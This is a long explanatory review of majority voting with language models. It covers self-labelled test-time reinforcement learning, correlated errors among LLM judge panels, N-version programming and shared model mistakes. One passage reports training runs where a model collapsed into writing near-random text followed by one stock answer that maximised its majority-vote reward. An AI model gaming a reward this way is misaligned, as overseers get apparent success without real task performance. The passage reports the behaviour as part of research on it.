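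A real update moves only part of the way towards these values, so the process takes more steps. He and colleagues prove that the favoured answer's share still approaches 100%, as long as each update raises that share and the vote never switches to another answer.

They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on the model's confidence instead of a majority vote. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start. On two it went from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong.

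### Collapse in longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers and tested it on competition problems that were not in the training data. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

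The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on real answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on real answers eventually reached, and then collapsed just as agreement between samples jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that answered "0" to every mathematics problem would earn full marks if graded by its own majority vote.

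The collapse did not happen when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all the samples for a question agree, every reward equals the average and the question no longer changes the model. With only 30 questions, the samples soon agree on nearly all of them, and training stops by itself. In a large set, there are always new questions on which the samples disagree, and giving one stock answer to everything may be easier to learn than solving them. Training on the small set also brought less benefit, as the trained model's 32-sample vote was only slightly more accurate than the original model's.

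He and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Changing the training settings delayed the collapse but almost never prevented it. They therefore describe training on small test sets as a safe use of the method. The model's AIME 2024 score rose even when it trained on 32 other problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong, so the gains don't depend entirely on correct labels.

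However, training on a small test set is not safe for every model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of its majority-vote labels were correct, and its agreement rate rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was much larger on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where vote-based training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

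Shafayat and colleagues found two simple ways to avoid the collapse. A developer can hold back 1% of the problems, obtain correct answers for them, and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. The developer can also take the original model's majority vote on every problem once and use those answers as labels throughout training. The fixed labels kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, so updating the labels as the model changed had little benefit. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but a model can't increase its reward by giving the same answer to every question.

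### When correct answers disappear

Harder questions have less reliable labels, so training on them helps less. Liao and colleagues report that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply from MATH-500 to AMC and again from AMC to the AIME. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

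Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training in three small models. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse at 21.6%. The decline was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

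On the problems that went wrong, the correct answer was often common at first. Lin and colleagues tracked how often a problem's majority answer changed between training steps. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority was still changing often, and 3.3% after it had settled. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still become the majority, the "extinction window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on the AIME.

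The 40/30/30 example shows why a model can correct a wrong majority vote only early in training. With 64 samples, the right answer still wins the vote about one time in six by chance, and training then rewards it. After one full update towards the wrong answer, the wrong answer's share is 64% and the right answer's is 18%, and the right answer wins less than one time in 10,000.

Lin and colleagues say that average accuracy hides this damage, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report that Llama's average accuracy rose from 43.9% before training to 52.1%. If 53.8% of its problems had ended with only 3.3% correct samples, the average could not have exceeded 48%, even with perfect scores on all the others. Either many of those problems lost only part of their accuracy, or the 52.1% comes from an earlier point in training.

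### Two sources of wrong labels

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a vote can produce a wrong label. The answer the model is most likely to give may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or that answer may be right but lose the vote in a particular batch of samples, which they call finite-rollout variation. Drawing more samples reduces finite-rollout variation but not population-majority bias.

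When a question has two possible answers, adding samples quickly makes the majority vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer. This makes a wrong label less likely if that answer is right and more likely if it is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question, going from 25 samples to 101 cuts the chance of a wrong label from 15% to 2%. If it is right 40% of the time, the chance rises from 85% to 98%.

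Wang and colleagues also tried 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on AMC problems. For a model that already did fairly well on these problems, more samples per question gave steadier labels and smoother improvement.

They conclude that nobody can generally tell that the most common answer is wrong without outside information, so their method deals only with chance variation. It makes smaller updates when the majority is weak, and it saves replies from questions that have reached unanimity so it can restore them if the majority later changes. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Those 24 comprise 18 clear wins, four ties, and two cases in which every method collapsed.

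### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues bring in outside information by running code. A second model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that sample counts as several votes, five in the best setting. Suppose 18 of 32 samples give the same wrong answer and 10 give the right one. If three of the right samples pass the check and no wrong ones do, the right answer wins with 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 votes to 18. But if one of the 18 wrong samples also passes, the two answers tie at 22.

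For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, adding the check raised post-training accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The check helped in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a few points. The largest effect was on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on plain votes lowered a small model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver as the checker raised it to 78.5%. The solver can fully test a proposed solution if the model translates the puzzle correctly.

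In mathematics, the check is much less reliable, because the program may repeat the solution's mistake or contain a new one. The checking model's verdicts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions were right only 73.2% of the time. Excluding all unverified samples worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes, and with a very weak checking model, the labels became less stable than with a plain vote. Checks changed the label on only 5.4% of the AIME problems, compared with 12.9% on MATH-500, even though wrong majorities are more common on the AIME, so many wrong labels evidently remained.

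### Rewarding only strong majorities

A plain vote treats a majority of 18 out of 32 the same as a unanimous one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this loss of information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving positive rewards only when the majority meets a strict threshold. Its method also marks some answers as probably wrong, so the model can still learn from questions without a clear winner.

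Shafayat and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea by keeping only the one-third of DAPO problems with the highest agreement. The model trained on them for three passes without collapsing and became about as accurate as one trained on the real answers to the whole set. This method needs no labelled data, but it leaves out the hard problems, where a developer might most want improvement. It also can't filter out a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. After two updates in the 40/30/30 example, the wrong answer has 83% of the votes and would pass most thresholds.

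Lin and colleagues instead track how the majority answer changes over time. Their method gives weaker rewards while that answer is unstable, small rewards to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and fewer updates once a disputed question has settled. Compared with plain vote training, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. They find that the method works best when a model starts with between 30% and 70% accuracy. If a model almost never produces the correct answer, the method has little to preserve.

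### A corrector trained on labelled data

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model as a corrector, using a limited set of questions with known answers. The training emphasizes popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones, the cases that a majority vote gets wrong. The corrector then stays fixed while the main model trains on other questions, whose answers are hidden. For each question, the corrector checks a solution that reaches the most common answer and, if it rejects that solution, checks one that reaches the second most common answer. If it rejects both, no sample earns a reward.

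On one set of 92,160 samples, the corrector reduced the number of reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365. It cut rewards for wrong answers by 73%, though it also withheld some rewards from right answers. Ignoring close votes cut rewards for wrong answers by a similar amount but lost more correct rewards.

Training with the corrector produced more accurate models than training with plain votes in all nine combinations that Shen and colleagues tried. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-1.7B on the AMC, where they repeated the training three times. Average accuracy was 55.4% with plain votes, 60.0% with the corrector and 64.7% with the real answers, so the corrector closed about half of the gap.

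In that comparison, the corrector had 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it corrected, so some of the gain may come from its size. In a single run with a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector, accuracy rose by only 1.0 point. The corrector also needs training. On AIME 2024, using the smaller corrector without training gave 19.0%, compared with 20.2% for plain votes.

The method also needs labelled questions, which in most of the experiments came from the same benchmark or another year of the same competition. One corrector trained on MATH problems helped on the AMC without further training, but all the tests were in mathematics. Each update took about 24% longer in the one case Shen and colleagues timed, not counting the time to train the corrector.

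## A panel of nine judging models

The corrector in the last experiment was a model trained on questions with known answers to grade another model's answers. More often, developers prompt a general-purpose model to score a reply or choose the better of two. They do this because a program can't check whether a summary is accurate, and human graders are slow and expensive.

In early 2024, the usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of three smaller models from different companies instead. One reason was that models tend to favour their own output when judging. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between replies from two anonymous models, one version of GPT-4 ranked fourth, but GPT-4 as judge ranked it second. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4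 did. The largest difference was on Natural Questions, where Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less.

The panel had a much smaller advantage over its own members than over GPT-4. Claude 3 Haiku alone reached a kappa of 0.75 on Natural Questions and slightly beat the panel on another set. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

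### Counting the votes of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent evidence a larger panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

The main task was language inference, in which a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). If the premise is "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "A musician is performing", most people would probably choose entailment, but some would object that the man might only be rehearsing.

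Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The last is slightly different, as it asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among those people. Each judge answered once per item, at a temperature of 0. The calculation then had three steps:

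1. For each judge, write a list of 1,000 numbers (the error vector), with 1 where the judge's label differs from the human majority and 0 where it matches.
2. Compute the correlation between the lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share w of the items, the correlation is (w − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).
3. Put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of votes.

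On MNLI, the main set, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of the items will both be wrong on about 10% if their errors are independent and on about 19% with this correlation.

Panels of five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, so judges six to nine added only about 0.2. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than 2.6 effective votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference to the nine-judge total, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

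### The accuracy of independent judges

To estimate how accurate independent judges would have been, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed and, within each group, recorded how often each judge gave each label for each correct label. A simulation then drew each judge's vote separately from these frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of the MNLI items, compared with 72% for the real panel.

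Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
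| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was a useful sign that the answer was right, but a far weaker one than it would be from independent judges, who would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, including 29 on which they all chose the same wrong label. Independent judges would produce fewer than one such item on average.

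Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94% to items being hard for every judge. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that people find easy but all the models misread counts towards correlation instead. Using ten difficulty groups instead of three raised the share to 13.5%.

Kohli also tried to close the gap with better weighting. One method gave more weight to accurate judges, and another estimated each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four sets. A third method used the correlations and closed 21% on RewardBench, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that no weighting could extract a third independent vote. However, giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI. Identifying that judge would require labelled items, as the accuracy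 weighting did.

RewardBench had the fewest effective votes in the table but the most accurate panel, another sign that this number alone doesn't determine how often a majority is right. To predict a majority's accuracy, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that the chance q of a correct vote varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For an average accuracy p and error correlation ρ, its two parameters are

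α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

The formula was designed for repeated samples from one judge, but it also fits Kohli's panel well. The nine judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average. With that accuracy and a correlation of 0.391, the formula predicts a majority accuracy of 71%, with all nine judges right on 29% of the items and all nine wrong on 4.7%. The observed figures were 72.0%, 29.0% and 5.1%. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of an unlimited number of such judges would be right on only about 72% of the items.

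### When an error is a difference of opinion

An "error" in the language-inference tests is a label that differs from the human majority's, and people disagreed with each other on many items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on 1,000 items from each of the same three sets, also balanced by human disagreement. Its figures imply that two randomly chosen annotators would give the same label on only about 55% of the MNLI items. A single annotator would then match the majority label on between 55% and 74% of the items. The average judge in Kohli's panel, at 67.5%, was within that range.

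Many of the judges' errors were answers that a substantial minority of people had also given. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement and 5 from the third with the least. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

Shared labelling habits also count as error. On 26 of the 51 items, the panel chose "contradiction" where most people had chosen another label. If models apply that label more loosely than people do, they will disagree with the human majority on the same items, even if they understand the sentences.

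Noise in the human labels can produce the same pattern. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared newer judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, where one user voted on each pair of replies. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But if three judges always recognized the better reply and users chose the worse one 15% of the time, all three judges would disagree with the user on 15% of the pairs, although independence would predict only 0.3%. Han and Kim acknowledge that they can't separate a shared bias from noisy voting. Kohli's 100 labels per item remove most of this noise, but not a consistent difference between how people and models use the labels.

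Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, however. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Disagreement among annotators about what a word means also can't explain the low figure on RewardBench.

### How many votes people provide

Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes for people on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for models. To calculate these, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled human labels and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable people, rather than following the same ten people through the 1,000 items. Using ten votes instead of nine makes only a small difference. The MNLI figure implies a correlation of about 0.08, and at that correlation nine people would provide 5.5 effective votes.

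The choice of standard matters much more. People's labels are compared with the majority label from the same group, so a shared habit counts as an error when most models have it but as correct when most people do. With enough people voting, their majority would be right on every item by definition, even though the AlphaNLI figure implies that no number of people could provide more than about six effective votes.

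Random mistakes also raise the effective number of votes. Suppose nine judges choose between two labels, with the same error rate and correlation as Kohli's panel. Replacing half of each judge's answers with coin flips would raise the error rate from 32% to 41%, but it would also lower the correlation to 0.09 and raise the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 5.3. The higher figures for people therefore show that their departures from the majority are more scattered, which doesn't make an individual person a better judge.

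Li and colleagues instead asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to match a panel of models. They compared each label's share of the votes from 32 judges with its share from 100 people. For m randomly chosen people on MNLI, the expected squared difference is 0.454/m. For the 32 judges it was 0.197, so the panel was worth 0.454/0.197, or 2.3 people. It was worth 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. When they instead matched the variety of the judges' departures from the human labels, the same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. By Kohli's measure, the panels provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The number of people a panel is "worth" therefore means little unless the matched quantity is also given.

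Models can also agree with each other, and people with each other, while the two groups apply different standards. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judging models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language sounded acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models' scores and 0.357 between two people's, but only 0.207 between a model's and a person's. On task quality, which has verifiable requirements, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.418, close to the 0.474 between people.

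These figures all compare two individual raters. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each model with the average of the three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. An average is less noisy than one person's score, and this alone made models seem to agree with people better than people agreed with each other.

Panels can agree closely with human reviewers when the criteria are specific. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, judges checked each response against a list of criteria. A single model judgment agreed with one human reviewer on 91.3% of the criteria and with the other on 88.5%. A majority vote of nine agreed with them on 92.4% and 89.7%. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%.

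### Close votes

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, August 2026) criticizes the effective number of votes because an average over all items can hide a large effect on a few of them. Seven models judged whether 3,241 programs were correct, without running them. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. The effective number of votes went from 2.61 to 2.57, a change well within the uncertainty, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

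All of this gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split 4 to 3, because changing one vote can't overturn a majority of 5 to 2. Accuracy on these close votes rose by 11.2 points. The corresponding gain was 10.4 points with nine judges and 23.3 points on another set of programming problems. A user could therefore run the tests only after a close vote and reach the same decisions.

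The effective number of votes also didn't reflect the improvement because it doesn't account for accuracy. Errors in the test results were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with each other (0.28). But the tests were right on 87.6% of the programs, while the seven judges averaged 74%. Replacing a weak judge with a much more accurate source of evidence helps even when the errors of both are equally correlated with the rest of the panel's.

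A single extra vote could not have corrected most of the panel's mistakes, since 370 of the 569 came on programs where the judges weren't closely split. The test results alone were more accurate than any version of the panel, and so was the best single judge, at 87.2%. Shu's tests had an unusual advantage because they were a subset of the tests that defined correctness, so they could miss a fault but never reject a correct program. A checker that also rejects some correct programs might help less.

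### Asking one judge again

Repeating one model's judgment is easier than assembling a panel, and it can reduce the noise in that model's verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Three identical runs at a temperature of 0 gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes differed between pairs of runs. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. They were concentrated on near-ties, where 43% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where the judge had a strong preference.

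A vote over repeated runs can help with such uncertain cases. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three models on deciding whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The majority verdict from three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run.

Voting over repeated runs helps less when the runs make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled individual judges several times at a temperature of 0.7 and found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. At 0.97, five votes are equivalent to 1.02 independent ones. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the small Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

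Even perfect repeatability is weak evidence about a judge's standards. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models scored 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average scores of nine people. Its scores were also 23 points too high on average on a 0 to 100 scale.

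The same is true of newer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every pair that Han and Kim repeated. But its kappa with the users' votes was only 0.30. This was the highest of the five judges, though noise in those votes would lower any judge's score.

Repeating a judgment also doesn't remove the effect of the prompt. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between identical runs. But 41.6% differed from the outcomes under the original instructions, mostly because the judge declared many more ties. The overall score was steady across runs with either prompt, but the two prompts gave scores about four points apart.

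If a judge favors a reply because it comes first or second, asking again in the same order would keep that bias in every vote. Judging each pair in both orders exposes it. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the replies.

Judges also differ in how generous they are. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models score each other's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.0, tied for the highest score it gave any model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 6.0. If one judge, picked at random from the panel, scores m replies to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

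σ_q²/n + σ_r²/(nm) + σ_e²/(nm) + σ_j².

The first two terms come from differences between questions and between replies, and the third comes from the remaining noise. The last term is the variance between judges in how generously they score, which adding questions or replies can't reduce. It was 0.34 for GPT-5.2's answers, so judges typically differed from the panel's average by about 0.6 points.

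Zhu and colleagues remove this term by rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the replies. This cancels out differences in the judges' average generosity and takes no more scoring than using one judge throughout. A bias that all five judges share would remain.

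## Combining models from different developers

Repeated samples from one model share its systematic errors, so an obvious remedy is to ask models from different developers. The panel of nine judges drew on seven model families but still provided only about two effective votes. The benefit of mixing models depends on how often separately built systems fail together, which software engineers studied in separately written programs long before language models existed.

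### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight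 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

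About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. The programs' failures would then be correlated in the same way as a model's samples on questions of varying difficulty.

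Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original conclusion was only that, for this application, calculations that assume independence overestimate reliability, though a vote among several versions may still be worth having.

### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. They tried each of 23 models from several developers in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

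Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The drop in the average overstates the benefit of voting, because one very faulty program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs can outvote it.

No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. The published counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing one mistake that affects those inputs, so that a vote fails whenever at least two of its three programs are among the 18. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

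Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared one model with several more directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests. They then calculated how much a majority vote would have gained if failures were independent, and what share of that gain it achieved. The share was 24% with five programs from one model and 44% with programs from at least two models. Varying the programming language had a smaller effect, and varying the style of the prompt had almost none.

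The absolute gain was small. A five-program vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Votes that mixed GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4.1-mini were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

### How often different models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong also choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers over 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards.

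| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. The published regression for Helm predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 percentage points. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies is therefore likely to get models whose errors overlap heavily.

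Models sold under different brands can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

More accurate models agree on more of their shared errors, but this doesn't prove that models are becoming more alike. Suppose a test has plain questions, on which errors spread evenly over three wrong options, and misleading ones, on which every error lands on the same option. If half the questions that two weak models both get wrong are plain and half are misleading, the models will give the same wrong answer on 67% of them. Two strong models that fail only on the misleading questions will agree on 100% of their shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key can have the same effect. Whatever the cause, a strong model used for a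 second opinion will repeat most of another strong model's errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure models' similarity separately from their accuracy. Their score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but they calculate the agreement expected by chance from the models' accuracies.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers are independent and their wrong answers are spread evenly, they can be expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of the questions. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one. By this measure too, the mistakes of leading models became more similar as their capabilities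 grew. But the calculation of expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so the score corrects for each model's overall accuracy but not for the effect of misleading questions.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They compared which tests a program failed rather than which wrong option a model chose. They also found that weaker models shared simple faults. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and 209 of these came from four models, none among the strongest. Whether better models fail more alike may therefore depend on the task and the measure.

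### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues in October 2026, directly tested voting across models from different developers. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option legal questions without internet access. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the models fail together.

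That conclusion is too strong. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat eleven of them, so a user who didn't know which model to trust would have done well to take the vote. Shared errors clearly explain a large part of the shortfall, but not all of it. If the models had kept their individual accuracies but made independent errors, their majority would have been right on roughly 98% or more of the questions. Equal voting also contributed, because Command R, which scored 57.7%, counted as much as Gemini.

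At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group collectively "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if fifteen models had each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the questions. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and the researchers label another as ambiguous.

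### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a general limit on accuracy from the all-wrong rate, β, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The limit applies to methods that return one of the models' answers. These include majority votes, routers, which pick a model for each question, and cascades, which ask a cheap model first and pass on the uncertain cases. If all the available answers are wrong, these methods must return a wrong answer, so their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A model that reads the other answers and then writes a new one doesn't face this limit.

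The average correlation between pairs of models, which developers often use to judge a group, doesn't determine β. The table shows two groups of three models, A, B and C, in the proportions that Chen uses to prove this.

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first group | Models that are wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | B, C | C |

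In both groups, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would give the same rate (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is 0. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second, so the upper limits on accuracy are 100% and 75%.

A group with a high limit can still have an inaccurate majority vote. If each question has only two options, the first group's majority is right on one question out of four, and the second group's is right on three. The first group's answers always include a correct one, but a method for selecting it would have to identify the questions on which the minority is right.

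Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same problem, using 330 problems from MATH-500. This happened on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a router that always picked the right model for each problem could have added at most 11.2 points. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of problems. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of language models but became steadily worse for larger groups.

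Seventeen problems is a small count, so the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The test conditions may also have caused some of the failures. Loo reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 with a single sample, which is hard to reconcile with 67 models, many of them newer, all failing on one problem in twenty. Chen excluded models designed purely for long reasoning and limited the length of replies. A program marked the answers, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could have been marked wrong for every model.

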